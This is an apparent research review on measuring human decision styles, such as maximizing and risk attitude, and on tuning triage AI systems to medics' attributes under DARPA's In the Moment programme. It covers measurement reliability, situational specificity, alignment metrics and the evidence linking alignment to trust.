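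Maximizers' higher salaries don't show how they chose between offers. They did not get significantly more interviews or offers, so having more options doesn't explain their higher pay. They relied more on rankings, family advice and comparisons with their peers, and they may have given more weight to pay. They were also less satisfied with the jobs they accepted. An AI choosing between two job offers for Hale could not tell from these results which one Hale would take.

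### Who relies on an AI

Decision style might also predict whether people let an AI decide, a link DARPA also asks researchers to study in its call. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked 810 volunteers to judge whether ten statements about nutrition were facts or myths. They could look at ChatGPT's answer to each one, and four of the ten answers were wrong. The questionnaire measured "buckpassing" (leaving decisions to others) and careful and panicky ways of deciding, but not maximizing.

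People who scored high on buckpassing looked at the AI's answer 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for low scorers. This difference was no longer statistically significant after Mei and colleagues controlled for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI (p = 0.06). High scorers were also more likely to say they had relied on the AI most or all of the time (20 versus 12 percent). More careful deciders spent longer reading the AI's explanations.

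The three decision-pattern scores together explained only 0.6 percent of the variation in who looked at the AI's answers. Adding consistent differences between participants and between statements raised this to 47 percent. People may well have had consistent habits in using the AI, but the questionnaire captured very little of them. There is even less evidence on maximizing. Mei and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Jugovac and colleagues that compared how maximizers and satisficers use AI recommendations and found no difference.

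Even a strong link between a person's buckpassing score and their choices would not show how to tune an AI's choices. Buckpassing is the tendency to leave decisions to others, and an AI that copied it would hand decisions back to the person who had just delegated them. The score is more useful as a warning that someone may accept the AI's mistakes.

### How much of a weak correlation is noise

Most of the correlations so far are weak, and measurement error is one possible reason. Random errors spread out the scores on both measures without making the two measures go together. The correlation therefore shrinks, as the attenuation formula describes:

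observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

The true correlation is the correlation between people's true scores, without measurement noise. For example, the two maximizing scales that Diab and colleagues compared had reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.80, estimated by Cronbach's alpha. Even if both scales measured the same thing, their scores would correlate at only √(0.68 × 0.80), or 0.74. The observed correlation was 0.48, which implies a true correlation of 0.48 / 0.74, or 0.65. Noise therefore explains some of the disagreement, but the scales would still disagree a good deal without it. The true correlation may be even lower, because the scales share three statements, which may inflate the observed correlation.

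The formula also shows how the police study could have missed a real effect. Suppose the true correlation between maximizing and a tendency to act is 0.50, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80, and the total of ten choices has a reliability of 0.20. The expected observed correlation is then 0.50 × √(0.80 × 0.20) = 0.20. A study of 96 people has only about an even chance of detecting a correlation that small.

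Correcting for noise in this way helps researchers understand the trait, but an AI has to work with the uncorrected score. A longer questionnaire would reduce the noise in that score, but not the noise in the person's choices.

### When questionnaires and tasks disagree

Risk preference has the same problem on a larger scale. Bagaïni and colleagues compared risk measures across 28 long-running surveys and found low agreement, with most correlations positive but small. They question whether self-descriptions, reports of risky activities and choices in tasks measure the same thing. A person who calls themselves cautious may still choose the riskier lottery.

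*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025) repeats a common rule that two measures of one construct should correlate at 0.5 or more. This is too strict for noisy measures. The pooled reliabilities are 0.61 for stated willingness to take risks and 0.25 for choices in tasks, so a questionnaire and a task that measured exactly the same thing would correlate at only √(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.39.

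The table shows what several observed correlations would imply at these reliabilities.

| Observed correlation | True correlation | Share of true variance in common |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 2% |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 7% |
| 0.20 | 0.51 | 26% |
| 0.39 | 1.00 | 100% |

If a questionnaire and a task correlate at 0.10, their correlation without noise would be above 0.20, but they would still have little in common. Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because the tasks in these surveys are about financial decisions, such as investments, gambling and insurance, while the questionnaires also cover areas such as health and recreation.

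Suppose Ortiz reports being cautious but takes large risks in a lottery task. An AI tuned to one result could behave in the opposite way from an AI tuned to the other. Neither measure is more suitable just because its name includes the word "risk", and averaging the two could produce an AI that matches Ortiz in neither setting. To choose between them, developers need to test which one better predicts Ortiz's choices in triage.

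## Whether a decision style carries over from one situation to another

DARPA's fourth premise is that an attribute carries over to new situations, even ones unlike those where researchers measured it. Developers might measure Ortiz at a desk, with written scenarios, and then use the tuned AI in a field hospital at night. If Ortiz decides differently there, the score is a poor guide, even if retests give the same result. Psychologists have argued about this problem since the 1960s, mainly about traits such as friendliness and conscientiousness.

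### Mischel's challenge

In 1929 the psychologist Theodore Newcomb published a study of 51 boys at a summer camp. He kept daily records of behavior such as how much a boy talked at the table and how much of the time he played alone. If being outgoing is a general trait, a boy who is more outgoing than the others at meals should also be more outgoing at play. But the average correlation across 21 situations was only about 0.14.

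In *Personality and Assessment*, the psychologist Walter Mischel (1968) reviewed the field and concluded that researchers had been looking for the wrong kind of consistency. They expected people to keep the same rank in every situation, and people didn't. The evidence suggested high situational specificity, which is the degree to which a person's behavior depends on the situation and doesn't carry over to others.

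Many psychologists took the book as an attack on the idea of personality. In *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, Mischel (2004) rejects that reading and calls it futile to keep arguing over whether the person or the situation matters more. Psychologists now widely accept that behavior in one situation only weakly predicts behavior in another. They still disagree about whether the variation is noise or part of what makes a person distinctive, and the answer affects what an AI should match.

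### Averages, patterns and distributions

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that one occasion is a poor sample of someone's behavior, and that researchers should average over many. If behavior in single situations correlates at 0.14, then by the Spearman-Brown formula the averages of two separate sets of 21 situations should correlate at 21 × 0.14 / (1 + 20 × 0.14), or 0.77. So some boys are more outgoing than others overall.

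But that is a correlation between two averages. A boy's average over 21 situations would correlate at only about 0.33 with his behavior in one new situation. Even averaging over an unlimited number of situations would raise this only to √0.14, or 0.37. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) compares averages to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but a forecaster also wants to predict the weather on a particular day.

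Mischel and Shoda argue that averaging discards stable patterns of the form "if this happens, this person does that". Their main evidence comes from another summer camp, for children with behavior problems, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. They recorded how the child behaved in five kinds of situation: when another child teased them or approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them.

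The researchers scored each child relative to the other children in the same situation, which removed any effect the situation had on everyone. They then split the occasions into two sets and checked whether each child scored high and low in the same situations in both. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than the others after a friendly approach from another child. A second child was most aggressive after a friendly approach.

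If such differences were only noise, a child's two profiles would correlate at zero on average. The average correlations were 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. The patterns are therefore real, but only moderately repeatable even after 167 hours of observation. Medics with shared training may have weaker patterns than children at a camp for behavior problems.

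Adults have distinctive patterns too, at least in some habits. *Behavioral Consistency in the Digital Age* used 28,692 days of smartphone records from 780 people. After training on six days of each person's app use, a statistical model identified the right person among the 780 more than a third of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent by chance. However, choosing an app is very different from choosing which casualty to treat.

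If-then patterns may also explain why people believe they are consistent. Mischel and Shoda reanalyzed observations of 63 college students in classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent from one situation to another than the other students. But their if-then patterns were more stable, with an average correlation near 0.5, while the other students' patterns were hardly stable. So when Ortiz says "I always decide the same way", this may mean the same way each time a certain kind of case comes up.

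William Fleeson proposed a third view in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001). Fleeson had people report every few hours, for two or three weeks, how they were acting at that moment. A typical person's behavior covered nearly the whole range from withdrawn to outgoing. Yet each person's average and the amount they varied were both very stable. Fleeson therefore treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states, with an average and a spread.

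| View | What an AI should match | What the AI would do for Ortiz |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein's averaging | One number, averaged over many situations | Use the same setting everywhere |
| Mischel and Shoda's if-then patterns | A separate tendency for each kind of situation | Recognize the situation and use the setting for it |
| Fleeson's distributions | The center and spread of Ortiz's behavior | Vary its choices as much as Ortiz does |

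Suppose that when evacuation is close, Hale treats the more survivable casualty first in 90 percent of cases and Ortiz does so in 10 percent. When evacuation is hours away, the percentages are reversed. If both situations are equally common, both medics average 50 percent and have the same overall distribution of choices. An AI that draws its choices at random from that distribution will agree with either medic half the time, which is no better than chance. An AI that uses each medic's if-then pattern can agree with that medic 90 percent of the time.

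A distribution preserves how much a person's decisions vary, which is one reason Cohn and colleagues use distributions as alignment targets. But it doesn't show which decisions the person makes in which situations, and an AI has to decide about a particular casualty.

### How much a general tendency can predict

The importance of if-then patterns depends on how large they are compared with the general tendency. Suppose researchers score medics' choices in many situations and subtract each situation's average. What remains is a sum:

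score = general tendency + person-by-situation pattern + noise

In this invented example, the general tendency has a variance of 20, the pattern 30 and the noise 50, for a total of 100. A medic's true tendency in one situation is the general tendency plus the pattern for that situation, so its variance is 50. True tendencies in two different situations have only the general part in common, and their correlation is

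20 / 50 = 0.40

Now suppose researchers measure the general tendency perfectly. A correlation is the variance that two measures share, divided by the square root of the product of their variances. The correlation between the general tendency and the true tendency in one new situation is therefore

20 / √(20 × 50) = 0.63

Improving the questionnaire cannot raise this figure, because the questionnaire is already perfect. The table compares other ways to learn how a medic tends to decide in the situation where the AI will work.

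| What researchers measure | Correlation with the true tendency in the situation that matters |
|---|---|
| One probe in a different situation | 0.28 |
| Unlimited probes in one different situation | 0.40 |
| One probe in each of 20 different situations | 0.58 |
| The general tendency, without error | 0.63 |
| One probe in the situation itself | 0.71 |
| Four probes in the situation itself | 0.89 |

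In this example, a single noisy probe in the right situation is more informative than perfect knowledge of the medic's general tendency. Retests in one situation can hide how poorly the results carry over to others, because the medic's pattern for that situation recurs every time. The average of twenty probes in one situation would have a reliability of 0.95 but would correlate at only 0.39 with the medic's true tendency elsewhere.

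Different variances could reverse the conclusion. If the general tendency had a variance of 45 and the pattern only 5, true tendencies in two situations would correlate at 0.90, and a general score would work in almost every situation. To find out which case applies to triage, researchers would need to give each medic several probes in each of several situations, because with one probe per situation they can't tell the pattern from noise.

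Tests would also have to vary the features of a situation that matter to the people in it. Mischel and Shoda recommend defining situations by such features, for example criticism or a lack of attention, instead of by place. In one early test, Cohn and colleagues set their scenarios in deserts, jungles, cities and submarines. If medics respond to whether help is coming and not to the terrain, agreement across these settings would be weak evidence that an attribute carries over.

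### The same people's maximizing in several domains

Three studies asked people how much they maximize in different areas of life. They disagree in emphasis more than in their numbers.

Kokkoris (2019), in *Maximizing Without Borders*, gave 78 Americans the Maximizing Tendency Scale. At least three days later, they rated whether they wanted the best or only something good enough in 29 decisions, from bottled water to a partner. Scores on the scale correlated at 0.42 with the total over all the decisions. The correlation was 0.41 in a second group of 227 Austrians. Kokkoris concluded that maximizing "transcends decision domains".

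A total over 29 decisions is the kind of aggregate Epstein recommended, but an AI usually faces one decision. The correlations with the totals, together with the totals' alphas (0.92 and 0.87), imply that the general score's average correlation with a single decision is about 0.23 among the Americans and 0.19 among the Austrians. The score therefore accounts for about 4 or 5 percent of the variance in a single decision.

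Moyano-Díaz and Mendoza-Llanos (2021), in *Yes! Maximizers Maximize Almost Everything*, asked 343 Chilean adults about 45 decisions in five domains, including health and finance. Despite the title, the general maximizing score correlated at only 0.19 to 0.29 with maximizing in each domain. The domain mattered more, with averages on a scale from 1 to 6 ranging from 3.8 for services and experiences to 5.2 for health. Even people who scored below the median on maximizing averaged 5.0 for health, compared with 5.5 for those above it.

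Even a satisficer wants nearly the best when choosing a surgeon, so an AI that accepted the first adequate surgeon would misrepresent almost everyone in the study. Maximizers and satisficers still differed when the stakes were high, but by less than half a point. Moyano-Díaz and Mendoza-Llanos had suspected that the difference would disappear.

Zhu, Wang and Xie (2022), in *Maximize when valuable*, wrote a separate set of statements for each of six domains and gave them to 315 students. Scores in different domains correlated at 0.44 on average, ranging from 0.18 between food and study to 0.68 between clothing and travel. Correcting for measurement error raises the average to about 0.54, somewhat higher than the 0.40 in the variance example. This figure may be too high, because the students answered everything in one sitting and in the same format, and a habit of agreeing with statements would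 raise all of a student's scores together.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the differences to what people value. In a second study, with 162 students, how much students valued clothes correlated at 0.74 with maximizing over clothes, but only 0.12 with maximizing in their studies. Some of this is close to circular, since someone who finds nice clothes appealing will naturally say they want the best ones.

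A third study, of 106 students, also measured behavior. The students used a travel website to choose sights for a trip to New Zealand, and those who valued travel more spent longer browsing (a correlation of 0.36). Ninety students valued travel and study differently and also reported maximizing more in one than the other. Of these, 62 said they maximized more in the domain they valued more, and 28 said the opposite. Value is therefore a useful guide to where a person maximizes, but there are many exceptions.

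Zhu and colleagues cite two further results that complicate the use of a questionnaire in triage. Satisficers were more likely to maximize when they chose for someone else, and maximizers stopped maximizing when they chose in private. Most statements in maximizing questionnaires are about choosing for oneself, but a medic always chooses for someone else.

One remedy is a questionnaire specific to the domain. Mikkelson and Pauley's Relational Maximization Scale (2013) covers only romance, with statements such as "I won't settle for second best in my romantic relationships". According to Zhu and colleagues, it predicted how people's relationships were going better than the general Maximization Scale did. But people may agree with another of its statements, "I constantly compare my current relationship to other potential relationships" (quoted by Cheek and Schwartz), because they are already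 unhappy with their partner. Part of the scale's success may therefore come from measuring the outcome it is meant to predict.

A triage questionnaire could have the same advantage and weakness. It should predict triage choices better than statements about radio stations do, but the more closely its questions resemble the decisions, the less reason we have to call what it measures a general style.

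### Effort, time pressure and risk

People also change how they decide within a single domain. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988), John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson had people choose among gambles, sometimes with unlimited time and sometimes with only seconds, while a computer recorded which payoffs and probabilities they looked at. Under time pressure, the same people worked faster and concentrated on the most important information. When the pressure was severe, they also tended to compare the gambles one feature at a time instead of examining each gamble in full.

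These changes made sense because, in the researchers' computer simulations, weighing everything lost much of its accuracy when time ran out before the process was finished, and simpler rules did better. Payne and colleagues concluded that people choose a strategy by trading accuracy against effort. A medic who considers every detail in a clinic but only one or two in an ambush may be making the same trade-off under different conditions. An AI set to the medic's clinic habits would be too slow in the ambush if the details had to be gathered by hand. If the AI already had the details, it would be a mistake for it to copy the medic's ambush shortcuts.

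Risk taking varies in a similar way. Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz, in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Attitude Scale* (2002), asked people about financial, health, recreational, ethical and social risks. Few were consistently cautious or bold, so someone who climbs mountains may keep all their savings in the bank. This is compatible with the general factor of risk preference that Frey and colleagues found, because a general tendency can leave most of the variation in one domain unexplained.

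Weber and colleagues also asked how risky and how beneficial each activity seemed. These perceptions explained much of the difference between domains, and changes in people's attitude toward perceived risk explained less. A climber may think climbing is safer than other people do. If Hale attempts a dangerous procedure that Ortiz avoids, Hale may think it is less dangerous than Ortiz does. An AI with a better estimate of the danger shouldn't copy Hale's boldness, because Hale might decline the procedure after seeing that estimate. Developers therefore need to ask medics for their estimates as well as their choices.

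### Mindsets and reversible choices

A situation can also put people into a maximizing frame of mind. In experiments reported in *The maximizing mindset*, Ma and Roese (2014) activated a tendency to compare options and aim for the best. This made people more likely to regret a purchase, return it or switch to another product, but only when they learned that they had not got the best.

The University of Chicago's press summary, *Are you a high achiever?* (2014), describes one of the seven experiments. Participants played a typing game that supposedly measured intelligence, then chose a backpack from five brands. The researchers told some, falsely, that they were in the top 10 percent for intelligence and told others that they were below average. Those told they were below average expressed more regret about the backpack.

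If a game can change how much someone maximizes, a questionnaire score may partly reflect what the person was doing an hour earlier. But in these experiments the mindset also spread from one task to an unrelated one, which Zhu and colleagues take as evidence that maximizing in different domains has something in common. Neither point shows that a medic's lasting tendency carries over, since a temporary mood can also spread between tasks.

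Rebecca Shiner's 2015 experiment with art posters shows that the same trait can have opposite effects in two situations. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset*, students ranked nine posters and could take home either their third or fourth choice. Some could exchange the poster within a month, and others could not. Maximizers were happier when they could exchange it, and satisficers were happier when they couldn't.

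The claim that maximizers are less satisfied with their decisions therefore needs a condition. In a follow-up, maximizers were especially likely to prefer the reversible version, but some of the most extreme ones wanted the choice to be final to cope with anxiety, so even the if-then rule didn't hold for all maximizers. Developers could use such results to decide whether an AI should offer someone a chance to reconsider. They are less useful for triage, where many choices are final for everyone, and they concern how people feel about a choice rather than which option they take.

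### When changed behavior expresses the same attribute

Cohn and colleagues respond to evidence that behavior changes with the situation by arguing that the attribute behind the behavior can stay the same. In their example, the medic turns to critical casualties "once enough lives are saved" without any change in the underlying attribute. They call this principle invariance, and warn that without it researchers could mistake adaptation for inconsistency.

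The idea is reasonable, and Mischel would agree with part of it. Sensible people distinguish between situations, so a medic who did the same thing everywhere would be a bad medic. But researchers can test the principle only if they predict the switch in advance. Suppose a medic makes 12 choices between a survivable casualty and a critical one. There are 2¹², or 4,096, possible sequences of choices. If researchers can name a new condition after each surprising choice, all 4,096 fit an unchanged attribute. If they allow a single switch from survivable to critical casualties, at any point, only 13 fit. If they state the point in advance, only one does. (Real choices are noisy, so researchers would have to allow for a few slips.)

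Knowing the attribute can be enough to predict how a person's choices will change with the situation. Suppose treatment would raise the survivable casualty's chance of living from 60 to 90 percent, and the critical casualty's from 5 to 25 percent. A medic who wants to save as many lives as possible should begin with the survivable casualty, because the gain is 30 percentage points instead of 20. Once that casualty is stable, further treatment might add only 5 points, so the medic should turn to the critical one, with the same goal as before.

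Researchers could test this with new cases in which treating the survivable casualty adds 30, 25, 15 or 10 points, while treating the critical one always adds 20. The medic should switch from one casualty to the other between 25 and 15. A medic who switches at some other point may estimate the odds differently, which researchers can check by asking for the estimates before the medic makes any choices. If those estimates don't explain the switch, the unchanged attribute has failed to predict it.

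A medic who turns to the critical casualty when another survivable casualty would gain more from treatment is no longer trying to save as many lives as possible. The medic is satisficing, or aiming to save "enough" lives by some standard. This may also be a stable attribute, but it is a different one, and an AI set to save the most lives would choose differently at that point.

Researchers could test this with Mischel and Shoda's method of using two separate sets of occasions. They would estimate a medic's switching point from half of the scenarios, use it to predict the choices in the other half, and compare the results with predictions from a single score that never switches. If the switching rule predicts the choices better, developers should give the AI both the attribute and the conditions under which the medic acts on it differently.

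## How AI systems were tuned to measured attributes, and whether people trusted them

DARPA's last two premises are that developers can tune an AI to an attribute, and that the tuned AI serves the person better than an untuned one would. Teams in the In the Moment program have built several ways to tune an AI. To find out whether tuning helps, the teams mostly asked people whether they trusted the AI's decisions and would delegate to it.

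### Instructions and votes

An early method relied on written instructions. Hu and colleagues gave language models 62 triage scenarios. Whoever wrote a scenario labeled its options as high or low on an attribute, and at least one other researcher checked the labels. In one scenario, six wounded soldiers reach a medic who has only an inexperienced assistant. The medic can treat three of them alone, giving them a high chance of survival, and leave the other three to the assistant with a low chance. Or the two can treat all six together, giving everyone a moderate chance. The label for splitting the patients is "high risk aversion".

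The label fits the definition of risk aversion. Suppose the high, moderate and low chances are 90, 50 and 10 percent. Both plans then save three people on average. If each patient's survival is independent of the others', splitting the patients is more predictable: the number of survivors has a standard deviation of √(6 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 0.7, compared with √(6 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 1.2, when the medic treats everyone together. But a medic who dislikes risk might still refuse to split the patients because doing so gives up on three of them. That medic would then be labeled as risk-seeking because of a concern for fairness.

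Hu and colleagues tuned a model by adding to its instructions a definition of the attribute and a description of how someone high or low on it behaves. Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, they also ran each question five times with the instruction for the target and five times with the opposite instruction. An option gained a vote each time the model chose it under the target instruction and lost one each time the model chose it under the opposite instruction.

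In this invented example, the target is high risk aversion, but the model leans toward treating everyone together. The votes might be as follows.

| | Split the patients | Treat all six together |
|---|---|---|
| Five runs with the "high risk aversion" instruction | 2 | 3 |
| Five runs with the "low risk aversion" instruction | 0 | 5 |
| First row minus second row | +2 | −2 |

A simple majority vote over the first five runs would result in treating everyone together. The weighted vote results in splitting the patients, because the instruction made that answer more common and the subtraction removes the model's own leaning.

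The larger Llama 2, the best of the four models, chose the labeled option about 50 percent of the time without tuning, 78 percent with an instruction and 85 percent with the weighted vote. Five votes under the target instruction alone did no better than one, so the weighted vote's gain came from the opposite instruction. Falcon, another of the models, did no better with tuning than without it. All four models date from 2023, and today's are far more capable.

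The labels were a bigger weakness than the models. In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported "frequent alignment errors" in the scenarios, so they revised the scenarios and expanded the set to 200. On the new set, GPT-4o (2024) matched high targets 89 percent of the time but low targets only about 50 percent, based on the majority of three runs. Their own method, which has the model list and weigh the features of each option before it chooses, raised the low-target figure to 68 percent. A low target can mean treating people unfairly, which developers usually train models not to do.

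These accuracy figures support the idea that developers can tune an AI to an attribute. They don't show that the AI matches a person, because the correct answers came from the people who wrote the scenarios, not from medics' decisions. The method also has only two settings for each attribute, high and low, and most people are in between.

### Scoring the options

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe a method with finer settings, which they call few-shot comparative regression. It takes three steps.

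1. For each attribute, the developers give the model a definition, a scale from 0 to 1, and five similar cases that already have scores.
2. The model looks at all the options together, writes down its reasons and scores each option on the attribute.
3. A simple calculation finds the option whose scores are nearest to the target, and the AI chooses that option.

With two attributes, the distance between an option and the target is

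distance = √((first score − first target)² + (second score − second target)²)

Suppose Ortiz's targets are 0.8 for risk aversion and 0.3 for protocol focus (sticking to the rules), and a casualty needs to reach a hospital.

| Option | Risk aversion | Protocol focus | Distance from Ortiz's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the helicopter, as the rules require | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| Send the casualty by truck on a safe road | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
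| Try a dangerous procedure on the spot | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.73 |

The AI would send the truck. If Hale takes over, developers only need to change the target and repeat the calculation, because the options keep their scores. Anyone who disagrees with the choice can look up the scores and the model's reasons for them.

Because the model scores the options but doesn't choose between them, its own preferences have less influence. Adams and colleagues found that models without a target favored options that scored high on moral values such as care and fairness, and they treat this as a bias to reduce. In triage, though, a preference for fair treatment is also a safeguard, and the method weakens it when a person's target for fairness is low.

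Adams and colleagues tested the method on chatbot answers to moral questions and ordinary requests. It beat the other tunable methods, but with small models it chose the answer nearest the target only 55 to 59 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for random choice. With a larger model it reached 59 percent on the moral questions and 68 percent on the ordinary requests. The company behind the method also used it in its triage system for DARPA, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*.

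When the options are far apart and an AI chooses the one nearest its target, a small error in measuring someone near the middle can reverse every decision. Suppose one option scores 0 on an attribute and the other scores 1. An AI with a target of 0.55 will always choose the second option, just like an AI with a target of 0.95, but an AI with a target of 0.45 will always choose the first. If Ortiz's true score is 0.52 and the typical measurement error is 0.1, there is a 42 percent chance that Ortiz's measured score will fall below 0.5 and the AI will always choose the option Ortiz slightly disfavors.

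### Distributions as targets

A single number also doesn't show how much a person varies, so Cohn and colleagues used the distribution of a medic's choices as the target. When they had few answers, they estimated the distribution by centering a small, smooth bump on each answer's score and adding the bumps together, a method called kernel density estimation.

To compare a medic's distribution with an AI's, they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suppose a medic chooses the more survivable casualty in 70 percent of cases and the more critical one in 30 percent, while an AI's shares are 40 and 60 percent. First average the two distributions, which gives 55 and 45 percent. Then calculate how far each distribution is from that average, using logarithms to base 2:

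medic: 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.55) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.45) = 0.068

AI: 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.55) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.45) = 0.065

The divergence is the average of the two results, about 0.067 bits. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap, so subtracting it from 1 gives an alignment score between 0 and 1.

That score is easy to misread because here it would be 0.93, even though the medic and the AI usually prefer different casualties. An AI with exactly the reverse of the medic's shares, 30 and 70 percent, would still score 0.88.

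An AI can also score higher while agreeing with the medic less often. An AI that picks at random in the medic's proportions gets a perfect score of 1, but it matches the medic's choice only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An AI that always treats the more survivable casualty matches the medic's choice 70 percent of the time but scores only 0.83. Someone who wants an AI to decide as they would in the case at hand would presumably prefer the second AI.

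Short tests add another problem, because a person's answers can differ between two tests even when the person hasn't changed. The table shows the average divergence between two sets of answers from the same medic, who treats the more survivable casualty 70 percent of the time in both tests.

| Probes in each set | Average divergence from chance alone |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.076 |
| 12 | 0.033 |
| 40 | 0.009 |

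With six probes, chance alone makes measurements of the same medic differ by more than the true difference between the 70/30 medic and the 40/60 AI. Kernel density estimation smooths out some of this noise, but it can smooth out real differences too.

### From ten participants to a link with trust

Cohn and colleagues first studied ten people, some of whom were medical professionals. The participants worked through three scenarios, and experts scored their answers on three attributes: willingness to deny or withdraw care, priority for patients' quality of life, and priority for the mission. The answers formed clusters, which Cohn and colleagues took as a sign that people have distinct decision styles. This is weak evidence because answers from ten people will often form apparent clusters by chance. Some of the clusters could also reflect medical training, which is a difference in skill rather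 than decision style.

In a small internal test of maximization, along with "orthodoxy" and "sacred values", Cohn and colleagues then compared two kinds of alignment target, a single number and a distribution. With single numbers, nearly all the alignment scores fell between 0.3 and 0.5, even for AIs designed to match perfectly. The scores spread out more with distributions, and the team used distributions from then on.

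The low scores for matching AIs were a good reason to abandon that way of scoring. Suppose a medic alternates between choices that score 0 and 1, so the target is 0.5. If researchers compare each decision with the target, every decision is off by 0.5, and even a perfect copy of the medic gets a score of 0.5. A better method should give matching AIs high scores and mismatched ones low scores. A wider spread of scores isn't enough to show this, because random noise would also spread them out. We also learn little about maximizing as a trait from the test, because Cohn and colleagues report only its results on the form of the target.

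The next study was the first to test whether alignment predicts trust. Its 32 participants included military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics. Researchers measured two attributes: the priority a medic gives to saving as many people as possible ("volume of life") and the priority given to patients expected to function well afterward ("quality of life"). The participants then saw decisions by anonymous decision-makers and rated their trust in those decision-makers. Nobody told them that some were AIs.

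Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust for either attribute. They had about 12 probes per attribute, but their early analyses had suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50. They also had only 32 participants. If each participant counted once, the study would have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.22. Each participant rated several decision-makers, which improves the odds somewhat, but the result still doesn't show that alignment has no effect on trust.

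For the third study, the team added an injury score for each casualty, calculated from vital signs, because participants in the previous study had often been unsure how to apply their own priorities. The team also added the options that the decision-maker had turned down, and used a new way to estimate distributions from few answers. This time, participants placed more trust in decision-makers who matched them on volume of life, and were more willing to delegate to them. For quality of life, the link was weak or inconsistent.

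The team changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered. More probes can't be the explanation, because each scenario now had only six. The injury scores may have helped by giving everyone the same information about the casualties. If Hale and Ortiz see the same score and still choose differently, a misjudged injury is less likely to be the reason. But medics in the field may have no such score, and their choices may depend more on how well they judge injuries.

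### Scoring the answers again

After seeing the weak result for quality of life, Cohn and colleagues changed how they scored the answers. Until then, each option had a fixed score based on expert judgment. The new method uses a calibration population, a larger group of people who answer both simple trade-off questions and the realistic scenarios. Their answers show how likely people with different priorities are to choose each option.

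Suppose that in one scenario, 80 percent of people who give high priority to quality of life choose the first casualty, compared with 40 percent of people who give it low priority. If Ortiz could equally well belong to either group and chooses the first casualty, the chance that Ortiz gives it high priority rises from 50 percent to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 67 percent

In a second scenario, the figures are 60 and 50 percent. If Ortiz again chooses the first casualty, the chance rises only to 71 percent, because that choice hardly distinguishes the two groups. A fixed score might count both choices equally, but the new method gives more weight to the more informative one, which is an advantage when there are only six probes.

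With the new scores, alignment predicted both trust and willingness to delegate for both attributes. But the participants had not seen any new decisions or given any new ratings. The researchers had changed only the calculation of alignment, and they changed it because the earlier one had given a disappointing result.

Researchers who analyze the same data in several ways are more likely to find a link by chance. If no link exists and they try five unrelated scoring methods, the chance that at least one produces a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. The risk here may be much smaller, because Cohn and colleagues report only one new method, and two methods applied to the same answers are related. There were also good reasons for the change unrelated to trust. Still, the result for quality of life is best read as a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would need to fix the scoring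 method in advance and apply it to new participants.

### The later study of military medical staff

McVay and colleagues report a larger study in a set of undated slides. The slides are probably from August 2026, because they are on the website where the Military Health System Research Symposium (MHSRS) posts presentations from its 2026 meeting. The Defense Health Agency's *Military Health System Research Symposium 2026* (2026) lists the meeting dates as August 3 to 6.

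The researchers recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and the results cover 64 of them. The study measured four attributes:

- Merit focus is the weight a medic gives to whether patients are morally responsible for what happened.
- Affiliation focus is the weight given to patients' ties to the medic's own unit.
- Personal safety is the priority medics give to their own safety.
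- Search or stay is the priority given to looking for more casualties over treating the current ones.

All four are priorities within triage, and the researchers measured them from choices in triage scenarios. Maximizing is not among them, since "search or stay" is about looking for more patients, not more options. The results therefore can't show whether a general decision style, measured with a questionnaire, would work as a target. The researchers did measure people in the kind of situation where the AI will work, which is consistent with situational specificity.

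The tuned AI matched its targets significantly better than a baseline AI on all four attributes. It also did better on combined targets based on actual participants' scores on all four. The advantage held for language models from different developers. These results are the program's best evidence that developers can tune an AI to an attribute.

To test trust, the researchers measured each participant's attributes and showed them decisions by three kinds of AI: one with a target close to the participant's own scores, one with a target far from them, and the baseline. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several attributes together. Both correlations are weak, though very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers deliberately chose AIs that were very similar or very dissimilar to the participant, so the correlation would probably be lower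 among AIs that varied less in their similarity.

When participants had to choose between the tuned AI and the baseline, they delegated to the tuned one 85 percent of the time. This is compatible with a correlation of only 0.22 between alignment and trust. For example, if Hale gives the tuned AI a trust rating of 4 and the baseline 3.5, while Ortiz gives them 2.5 and 2, both would choose the tuned AI. Yet the correlation between alignment and trust across the four ratings is only 0.32, because Hale's and Ortiz's ratings differ more from each other than the two AIs' ratings do. The 85 percent therefore shows that most people preferred the tuned AI, but not that they trusted it much more.

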